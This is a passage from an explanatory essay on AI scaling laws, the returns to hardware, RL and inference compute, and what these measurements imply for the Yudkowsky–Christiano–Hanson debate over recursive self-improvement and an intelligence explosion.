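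Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI changed how it used the compute. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then train it further to be useful (post-training). Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. The tenfold reduction varies by benchmark, and Epoch describes it as a rough estimate from limited data.

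OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models take longer to experiment on and competitors were ahead in programming. OpenAI therefore used less compute for GPT-5 for business as well as technical reasons, and this choice is not evidence that a larger GPT-5 would have been no better.

The figure for training compute also covers only the final run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, as with Phi, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count too.

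### Estimating the part due to hardware

One way to separate hardware from everything else is to measure the slope within families and apply it to the whole record. Ho and colleagues did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share their algorithms and data. They used the formula

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b rises as methods improve. On average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability. On the same scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units.

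The leading models had been improving by 0.55 units a year. If their training compute had grown fivefold a year, hardware would have contributed about 0.27 units a year, or half the improvement, which is close to Grace's estimate for chess. But the leading models' compute had not kept up with that of the largest training runs. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Tripling the compute adds 0.18 units, while o3 scored 0.91 units above GPT-4. By this calculation, extra training compute accounts for at most a fifth of o3's gain over GPT-4.

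The apparent return, measured in time horizon, depends heavily on which models are compared. The first three rows of the table are calculated as if all progress came from hardware. The last row combines the Llama slope with the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to relate capability to time horizon.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in horizon | Implied growth in horizon for ten times the compute |
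|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly trend, horizon doubling every 7 months | 5 times | 3.3 times | 5.5 times |
| Yearly trend, horizon doubling every 4 months | 5 times | 8 times | 20 times |
| GPT-4 to o3 | Less than 3 times | About 28 times | More than 1,000 times |
| Within Llama families | 10 times | 4.2 times | 4.2 times |

The last row comes closest to holding the method fixed, but it is still rough. Its horizon is converted from other test scores, and its Llama models are much weaker than current systems and do not use long chains of thought.

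The value of k is also uncertain. It was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A lower k means that added compute explains less of the observed progress and better methods explain more. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. That factor is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. With statistical error included, it ranges from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50.

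Epoch AI's newer scores for the same families show where some of the uncertainty comes from. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times the parameters of the smallest, was trained on the same text, and scores 15 ECI points higher. But the 34-billion-parameter version scores a point lower than the 13-billion one. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion adds only 3.5. That could mean returns are falling, but the 90% ranges for the two larger models overlap by about 2.6 points.

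The calculation also assumes that better methods raise b without changing k, as Baidu's early experiments suggest. But if a new method works best at large scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems, receives a reward for correct answers and is adjusted to make rewarded attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the return to this kind of compute in a controlled way. They spent over 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practiced mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems they had kept out of the training set. The share it solved followed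 an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling the share approaches as compute C grows, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems at the start, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half its gain by 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It solves 40% of the problems at 2,000 GPU-hours, 56% at 20,000 and just under 60% at 200,000. The first tenfold increase in GPU-hours adds 16 points and the second adds 3.

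The training method can change the ceiling. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of hardware would have closed that gap under the old method. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that performed better with little compute had lower ceilings, so a developer who ran only small experiments would have picked the wrong one.

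Khatri and colleagues predicted the results of long runs well, but they did not extrapolate far. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and forecast the next 50,000. That only doubled the compute, a far smaller range than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered. The ceilings also apply to a fixed model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, and more varied problems might raise them.

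*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added these results, reports that a much larger model matched an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and then surpassed it. The return on RL compute therefore depends on how much compute the developer has already spent on pre-training, so it would be misleading to estimate the two returns separately and add them.

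### Longer reasoning compared with more training

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, by letting it write a longer chain of thought. In October 2025, Toby Ord compared this with RL using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times as much compute per answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in RL helps about as much as letting the model reason three times as long.

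The gains from RL training and from longer reasoning are hard to separate, because RL also teaches models to use long chains of thought productively. Ord found that most of the initial gain from reasoning models came from using chains about 30 times as long, and that the gain at a fixed length was smaller. A developer pays for training once, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

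Ord also compared RL with pre-training. He assumed that a jump between GPT generations, which used about 100 times the pre-training compute, gave the same improvement as using about 1,000 times the compute per answer. Since RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as compute per answer for the same gain, he estimated that the same jump through RL would take a million times the RL compute.

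Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first, because it used so little compute. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close to it. He expected that RL could grow tenfold at most once more without greatly increasing the total.

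The estimate of a million is uncertain. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, and the slopes come mainly from one contest. It is also unclear how much compute per answer a given increase in training can replace. Ord cites Jones's board-game experiments for this rate, but Jones found that ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search. At that rate, 100 times the training would replace 225 times the compute per answer, and the figure for RL would fall from a million to about 50,000. More broadly, the return to RL varied so much between methods in Khatri and colleagues' results that OpenAI's charts may describe only the method OpenAI used at the time.

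Epoch AI reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month before Ord. It estimated that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Under Ord's figures, tripling RL compute would help only about as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 1.4. The estimates may differ partly because Epoch was describing the first gains from a new method, while Ord was asking what would happen once those gains ran out. Epoch also expected the rapid growth in RL compute to last little more than another year, since RL would soon take up most of the training budget.

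The best ECI score rose by 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, slightly faster than before. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gain came from larger pre-training runs, more RL, longer reasoning or better methods, because public estimates of training compute are missing for the closed frontier models of 2026. A reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes compute data as much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Even for GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to work from a likely cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, which leaves a more than fourfold range in the total.

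## What the curves imply for the intelligence explosion dispute

Yudkowsky asked in 2013 about the return on cognitive reinvestment, and the return to hardware is only one part of that. None of the scaling-law papers from Baidu, OpenAI or DeepMind presents its curves as an answer to him, so reading them that way is an interpretation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) come closest to making the connection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They model the feedback from AI systems to AI research, and write that one number in the model, the response of capability to training compute, is "precisely the object estimated by scaling-law studies". They cite Yudkowsky's writing from 2001 and 2008 for popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement", but do not mention his 2013 paper.

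Yudkowsky returned to that paper in September 2021, in a written debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He cited it for its evidence from human evolution, although OpenAI's scaling laws had been public for more than a year and a half. Loss curves came up only briefly. Christiano asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive once AI systems reached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether the graphs had jumped when researchers adopted the Transformer. Christiano said they hadn't really, and added that the Transformer came before researchers started testing models on tasks where the architecture helps a lot.

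### Christiano's case for gradual change

Christiano argued that language models improve continuously as developers scale them up, so a new ability is usually too weak to be of much use at first and grows more valuable from there. He had made the general case in a February 2018 essay, writing that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that should already have a large effect on the world. To make the claim testable, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

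In the discussion that followed the debate, Christiano guessed that AI efficiency would double about once a year while humans did the research, and about every six months once AI systems did most of it. He expected the doublings to keep getting shorter after that. Yudkowsky's 2013 illustration of researchers who run on the computers they improve follows much the same pattern. They disagreed mainly about the lead-up. Christiano thought AI systems would overtake human researchers when the two were improving AI at about the same speed, because any much faster system would have had a slower predecessor that overtook humans earlier.

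The scaling laws support Christiano on loss, which OpenAI forecast accurately for GPT-4 from much smaller runs, but his argument is about usefulness over time. Even if usefulness rises smoothly with compute, it can jump over time if someone suddenly buys far more compute. Christiano accepted this, and explained the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as the result of a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expected no such jump in general AI, because by then companies would already be spending so much that nobody could easily outspend the rest. He also said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the total ever spent on AI research were $100 billion and spending then jumped to $1 trillion in a single year.

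In 2021, Christiano put AI research spending at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, partly because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning that much in most industries. By 2025, OpenAI alone was projecting about $9 billion for research compute. That is far below trillions, but spending has so far moved in the direction Christiano expected.

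### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky doubted that smooth progress in technology becomes smooth progress in thinking, and then smooth effects on the world, though he did not dispute that some measure of progress would look smooth. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Christiano replied that usefulness should improve more steadily in AI because AI developers select for it and evolution did not. Yudkowsky answered that what evolution selected for did not matter here, because humans show that a small change in design can bring a large gain in generality, and AI developers might come across such a change too.

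He also returned to the chain reaction comparison. A reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001, despite a tiny difference in design. A smooth loss curve fits either case, because the experiments behind it contain no feedback. Researchers chose the compute in advance, and the trained models did not help build the next ones.

Yudkowsky allowed that the decisive technology might bring no big jump on existing tasks and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were testing. Such an ability could easily fail to show up in average loss, or in a test on which every small model scores at chance. But this possibility is compatible with almost any record of smooth progress. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without predicting new ones, and offered to bet on nearly any question about AI or technology. Yudkowsky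 answered that they would both extrapolate the same straight lines in the near term, and that he thought much of the future was unpredictable.

Yudkowsky objects to forecasting from compute in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2021. He begins with Hans Moravec's 1988 projection of strong AI by about 2010, then turns to a later forecast that compared the compute needed to train an AI with biological quantities and put the most likely date around 2050. The forecasters' side of the dialogue suggests treating this estimate as a rough upper limit, since new methods will probably reach the goal with less compute. Yudkowsky replies that the proposal already assumes ten trillion times the computation of the single human brain that earlier forecasters used. He concludes that we can learn very little from such an estimate about when AI will arrive.

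Later developments partly support both sides. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra's forecast was right about the power of scaling and predicted the AI boom. But its date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The date fared about as badly as Yudkowsky had warned. As he had also expected, new methods, such as those behind reasoning models, changed how much capability a given amount of compute produces, though they did not replace the language model with something unrelated.

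Some people still expect another method to replace the Transformer. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a future kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario AI-2027 assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. It describes its own view as wildly different from what has happened with language models. If such a method exists, curves measured on Transformers don't show how it would scale, so the scaling laws neither support the argument nor count against it.

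### Hanson, the fizzle and the growth in spending

Hanson's gradual view is older than the scaling laws. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in 2008 he expected a change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which various people invent and improve technologies over decades. That argument comes from economic history, and a loss curve does not test it directly.

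In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectation that abilities would stay specific to their fields. He added that events between 2015 and 2020 had turned out further from Hanson's position than he himself had predicted, which he counted as his own error. GPT-3 is good evidence for generality, since one training objective produced a model that could attempt many kinds of task. It is weaker evidence for a sudden explosion, because its makers got much of the gain by applying about a hundred times as much compute to a known method. Hanson's claim that architecture matters only modestly also fits the Baidu results.

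The shape of the curve supports the people who expected a fizzle, since even a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly. Ord's paradox is a modern version of this point. But the fizzle scenario of 2013 also included an economic claim that better chips would add too little to give anyone a reason to build more factories. The opposite happened. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Small falls in loss came with abilities that customers would pay for and that investors expected to be worth much more.

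Feedback from AI models into AI research could still fizzle even as spending grows. A company can profit from a model that is slightly better at writing code even if that model barely speeds up the design of its successor. The growth in spending shows that added hardware was worth buying at the prices of the time. For an explosion, models would have to produce enough research, or earn enough money, to make each round of improvement come faster than the last.

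### From a lower loss to a faster laboratory

A loss curve can support a growth forecast only if lower loss makes models more capable, more capable models produce more research, and that research leads to better systems. Experiments on tasks provide some evidence on the first step, at least when the training text and method stay fixed. There is much less evidence on the other two.

Estimates of AI's effect on research output vary widely. One trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers. Technical workers in a later METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's engineers reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues point out that self-reports are hard to interpret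 and that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Lines of code are also a poor measure, because discoveries need not increase in proportion to the amount of code written.

More research may also fail to improve the next system by much, because the easy discoveries come first and AI may help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI researchers cut the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5% of what it was. Efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on that process can save at most another 0.5% of the original compute. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a program run faster, and less where it takes many, such as choosing a new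 network design.

A calculation shows how much depends on the unmeasured links. Effective compute is hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result counts the same as doubling the hardware. Suppose two laboratories start with the same model, trained with 10^24 operations, and AI systems do all the research at both. Both follow the refitted DeepMind curve, on which each doubling of effective compute divides the removable loss by 1.13. The first doubling takes a year, and each later doubling requires 20% more research than the one before.

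The laboratories differ only in the assumed effect of loss on research speed. At one, research speed is inversely proportional to the removable loss, so ten times the effective compute makes research 1.5 times as fast. At the other, it is inversely proportional to the cube of the removable loss, and the same increase makes research 3.4 times as fast. The time each doubling takes is the time the previous one took, multiplied by 1.2 and divided by the gain in research speed.

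| | Inverse of removable loss | Inverse cube of removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research speed per doubling | 1.13 times | 1.45 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 15 months | 5.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 20 months | 2.2 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 13.2 years | 4.9 years |
| Loss after ten doublings | 1.86 nats | 1.86 nats |

The two laboratories have the same curve of loss against effective compute, but one slows down over time while the other speeds up so much that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than six years. Progress switches from slowing to accelerating at a power of about 1.5, and nobody has measured the real figure. The outcome is just as sensitive to how much research each doubling takes. If each doubling took 10% more research than the one before, instead of 20%, the slower laboratory would accelerate too.

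*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same balance as a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This threshold does not correspond to any particular level of capability. A laboratory could cross it before its test scores began rising faster, and scores could also rise rapidly for other reasons while the number stayed below 1. The faster growth in the ECI since 2024 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the number has passed 1.

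### Compute-centered and software-only models

Formal models fill in the missing links with explicit assumptions. An early example was Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Its framework centers on compute, so its forecasts depend partly on how much capability added compute brings.

Forethought's 2025 report on software progress with fixed hardware assumes that AI systems can already do all the work of AI research, and that laboratories can run far more of them than there are leading human researchers. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers. The result depends on whether software improves faster than the required research effort grows.

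Forethought estimated the rate of improvement from how much less compute later systems needed for the same performance. The compute needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved about every eight months, though that estimate left out improvements in post-training. The cost of running models of equal performance had halved about every four months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware. Forethought settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models. It judged that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers working on it, which in its model means that progress would accelerate.

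Even a software-only model of the intelligence explosion relies on the hardware curves. Forethought notes that developers can turn a gain in training efficiency into greater ability by training what amounts to a larger system on the same chips. How much ability they gain depends on the return that scaling laws describe. If better algorithms work equally well at every scale, a laboratory that makes its algorithms ten times as efficient on fixed hardware is in roughly the same position as one with ten times the hardware.

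### Whether researchers can replace compute

Forethought's conclusion also depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. AI researchers test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as many automated researchers and no more compute. If research output is the square root of the product of researchers and compute, it rises tenfold. If testing each idea takes a fixed amount of compute and the computers are already fully occupied, output does not rise. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which case is closer to the truth from how laboratories had responded to changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their results were inconclusive.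 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Forethought acknowledges the limit on experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation, but replies that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could keep doing so. That reply is weaker if better algorithms help only on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that pre-training efficiency had improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

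They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. An automated laboratory with fixed hardware would then stall, however good its researchers were. Cunningham and colleagues also give another explanation for Gundlach's result. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had reason to look for algorithms that suited large computers. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that suit the hardware they have. We cannot distinguish between these explanations using the historical record, because compute never stopped growing.

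### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask about a weaker event than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. Under what they call self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up without any increase in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. In their simplest calibration, this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

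- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point;
- the number of ECI points gained from a given proportional rise in efficiency.

The estimate uses a growth ratio of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The ECI gain comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, assuming that efficiency has the same effect as compute. The gain is 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for ten times the compute. One more ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

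Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each ECI point has actually sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's engineers now work four times as fast because of Claude, each point has made them about 9% faster. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold speedup over the same period. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

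The gap between 9% and 15% is less secure than it looks. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Values in Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| Efficiency grows fourfold a year, as Forethought estimates | 12% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite | 7% |
| Return to compute measured within the Llama 3.1 family | 29% |

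If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the observed 9% would be above the threshold. If the return to compute were that of the Llama 3.1 models, which gained only 13.5 ECI points from about 50 times the compute, the 9% would be far below it. The return from the Llama 2 models is almost exactly the 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues used. Uncertainty about how much capability added hardware provides therefore makes it uncertain whether growth would sustain itself.

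The 9% is probably too high for the whole laboratory, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and engineering labor is only part of research. It is also an average over more than a year, and the value of each added point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean AI has become much more useful to researchers. It also means research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold unless efficiency sped up as well. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

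The calibration uses the ECI as its only measure of capability, but Cunningham and colleagues also model a case in which the abilities useful for AI research improve separately from the broader abilities that affect the economy. If training mainly improves performance on tasks that programs can check, algorithms could improve faster and faster while most of the economy changed little. Neither side described quite that outcome in 2021, when Christiano looked for early economic effects and Yudkowsky expected a system with broad abilities.

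A slower loop needs no AI researchers. Better models earn more money, which buys more compute, which produces better models. This loop depends directly on the return to hardware. With the same value of 6.5, and ignoring gains from more data, it would sustain itself if each ECI point raised the money available for compute by more than about 15%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 8% per point. That figure is rough, since investors have paid for much of the hardware in advance and some of the revenue growth would have happened without better models.

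## Which organizations produced the evidence, and why

Most of the loss curves behind these calculations came from companies deciding how to train their next models. Four papers established the main methods.

| Paper | Authors' institutions | Resources | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Baidu | About 50 years of GPU time | Setting accuracy targets, deciding whether to enlarge datasets, finding faults in training, designing computing systems |
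| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | MIT, York University, Harvard, Tel Aviv University and the company Neural Magic | Roughly 400 combinations of model and training set, with up to about 45 million parameters | Finding how much data and how large a model a target error requires |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University | Models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens of text | Dividing a fixed compute budget |
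| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind | Over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, then one of 70 billion | Choosing model size and amount of text for a known compute budget |

### What each group needed to know

Hestness and colleagues started from Baidu's products. Larger training sets and models were widely expected to improve accuracy, and the researchers wrote that better products attract users, which brings more investment in development. In this commercial cycle of reinvestment, people do the research at every stage rather than using networks to design better networks.

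Baidu studied the inputs to progress that it could control. Its researchers wrote that advances in network design often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can plan to collect more data and use more processors. They called this approach a lower-risk complement to the search for better designs. Yudkowsky had expected better-designed minds to help more than larger ones, but a company could agree with him and still prefer to study size because it can budget for it.

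A company can also use the exponents to choose its chips. Less precise arithmetic makes a chip faster but can make a model less accurate. The trade is worthwhile if the extra speed lets developers train on enough additional data to recover the accuracy. If the error rises by 20%, Baidu's exponents imply that recovering the loss takes about 1.8 times as much data in speech recognition but 14 to 16 times as much in word prediction. The same chip could therefore suit one product but not another. Hardware had already limited Baidu's researchers, whose longest training runs took six weeks and whose largest models often ran out of GPU memory.

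DeepMind had to choose the size of its next large model using evidence from much smaller ones. Hoffmann and colleagues explained that a laboratory often knows in advance how many processors it will have and for how long, and that a very large model is usually too expensive to train more than once. Researchers can train ten versions of a small model and keep the best, but ten versions of Gopher would have taken ten times Gopher's compute.

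Choosing the wrong model size was expensive. DeepMind estimated that a model with Gopher's 280 billion parameters would have been the right size for about 17 times the compute used to train Gopher. An oversized model also costs more every time someone uses it.

University researchers needed forecasts for a similar reason. Training costs were at least as much of a problem for them as for companies, and Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote that training high-performance models had become prohibitively expensive. Their funding included grants from the US National Science Foundation and the US Air Force's research office.

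### What the papers cite

The Baidu, MIT and OpenAI papers cite no work on the intelligence explosion, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not mention it in their main text. Baidu's researchers cited the theory of learning curves, and OpenAI's also cited work on the physics of complex systems. The papers' citations are weak evidence about what the researchers knew or cared about, because a paper on training budgets has no need to cite Good or Yudkowsky.

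OpenAI's researchers came closest to the older debate when they discussed what a falling loss means. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks. They warned that smooth improvement could hide large qualitative changes, just as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over much the same point the following year.

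Christiano also connects the two groups directly. Yudkowsky thanked him for feedback on the 2013 paper. Christiano later worked at OpenAI, and Kaplan and colleagues thanked him in 2020 for discussions and comments on drafts. They also thanked Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of AI timelines relied on estimates of training compute. At least two people who helped with OpenAI's paper therefore knew the wider debate well. The acknowledgments do not show whether either influenced the choice of experiments.

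### What MIRI planned

MIRI, by contrast, had planned a thesis-sized modeling project based on history. Yudkowsky announced a private mailing list that qualified researchers could apply to join. MIRI would publish its work on the subject there first, and other researchers could do the same.

MIRI set a high standard for funding. It wanted work that could help settle its internal debates and policy questions, and a formal model would have to compete with informal arguments its staff had already developed in detail. It also wanted to be confident that a researcher did not begin with a strong bias, including one toward neutral or uncertain conclusions. Researchers did not need to know the intelligence explosion literature, since a newcomer could read the few earlier debates and talk to the people involved.

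Yudkowsky judged research by whether its results would change what anyone did. A formal argument that an intelligence explosion was likely would have been of little use to him, because he already believed that and would not have changed his policies. He thought such an argument could still persuade academics, and that a result against his view would be very valuable, though he did not expect one.

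The return to hardware mattered for policy. Yudkowsky explained in a footnote that if algorithms gave a much larger advantage than hardware, people who wanted a safe outcome should care most about careful projects having the smartest researchers. If hardware gave the larger advantage, they should care more about those projects having access to computing power. MIRI therefore had a use for the answer, even though Yudkowsky did not expect strong data on it.

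The historical part of MIRI's plan produced Grace's study of progress in six fields. Other organizations, including Open Philanthropy in 2023 and Forethought in 2025, later built formal models of how AI feeds back into AI research. Those models resemble the explicit growth curves Yudkowsky had asked for. By then, their builders could also use measured returns to compute, which MIRI's plan had not included.

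### Why MIRI did not run the experiments

The most obvious explanation is the money needed for computing. The table shows how long three of the models would take to train on a computer running at a hundred trillion operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the human brain. The calculation uses the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Training run | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
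| MIT's largest language model, one pass through 100 million words | 2.5 × 10^16 | 4 minutes |
| OpenAI's largest model in the 2020 experiments, at the standard training length | 1.2 × 10^21 | 4.5 months |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | About 180 years |

A small nonprofit could not have trained Chinchilla, or repeated OpenAI's experiments on the computers of 2013, but it could have afforded something like the MIT experiments, even with many passes through the text. Ken Thompson had already measured how much a chess program improved with more search in 1982, and Jones later studied Hex with about 200 small networks. Companies were able to extend the curves so far because they had the money, but a lack of money does not explain why MIRI's plan contained no experiment of any size.

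The value of a small experiment in 2013 is harder to judge, because the Transformer did not yet exist and a curve measured on older networks might not have applied to it. Baidu's results suggest that the slope might have carried over, since changes in design barely affected it, but nobody knew that in 2013.

Need explains better than money alone why AI companies produced this evidence. A company about to train a model had to choose the model's size, even without good evidence. OpenAI's and DeepMind's rules recommended very different sizes for the same budget, so a more accurate exponent changed the company's choice. MIRI faced no comparable decision. Its choice between supporting researchers and supporting access to hardware was still in the future, and a scaling exponent would not have settled it.

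The companies could also measure loss easily, because ordinary text contains the right answer for every prediction and a computer can calculate the loss without a human judge. Loss also suited their problem better than it suited MIRI's. To choose between two models trained with the same compute, a company mainly needs to know which is better, and a lower loss is a reasonable guide to that. To estimate the return on cognitive reinvestment, MIRI would have needed to know how much better one model was than another at research. Nobody had a unit for that in 2013, and there is still no accepted one.

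Yudkowsky chose historical modeling partly because of his view of what researchers understood. He described how the physicist Enrico Fermi started the Chicago pile, having calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and the neutron level rose and leveled off after each step. Before the final twelve-inch pull, Fermi correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing.

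In Fermi's experiment, people changed one input and measured the result. But Yudkowsky emphasized that it was safe because Fermi understood neutrons and uranium. If Fermi had only watched the graph and assumed the trend would continue, he could have caused a disaster. Researchers had no comparable understanding of thinking systems, so Yudkowsky thought they should aim for cruder answers.

OpenAI's researchers measured the scaling laws without first explaining why they held. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They hoped that someone would find the theory underlying the scaling laws. The gas law was useful before physicists could derive it from the motion of molecules, and the scaling laws were useful for planning training runs without such a theory.

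Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect little from experiments on weak systems that try to improve themselves. One possibility he saw was that an AI would be unable to help with its own design until it was good at computer science, just as mice would have a hard time improving mice. This is a good reason not to look for an intelligence explosion in a small program, but a weaker objection to measuring the return to hardware, which requires no self-improvement.

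Nobody at MIRI seems to have explained why the plan left out such measurements, so any ranking of these reasons is partly a guess. The MIT work suggests that a measurable target and a practical question were enough to start the research. The companies' money mattered more later, when researchers still had to find out whether the curves continued at larger scales.

### What outsiders could do and check

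University researchers also produced some of the evidence. The MIT team published its formula for the joint effect of data and model size before OpenAI published its own. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that one version of the MIT paper, which made similar predictions, appeared after they had finished their work. The MIT team also tested about as many combinations of model and data as the number of models DeepMind later trained, although MIT's largest network had less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's parameters.

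Outsiders also improved the companies' results. Epoch AI corrected DeepMind's constants without training any large models, by refitting the formula to data from DeepMind's graph of individual training runs. The case for company dominance is therefore weaker than the table of papers suggests, but outside checking still depends heavily on what companies publish. Epoch AI could not have refitted the formula this way if DeepMind had published only its conclusions.

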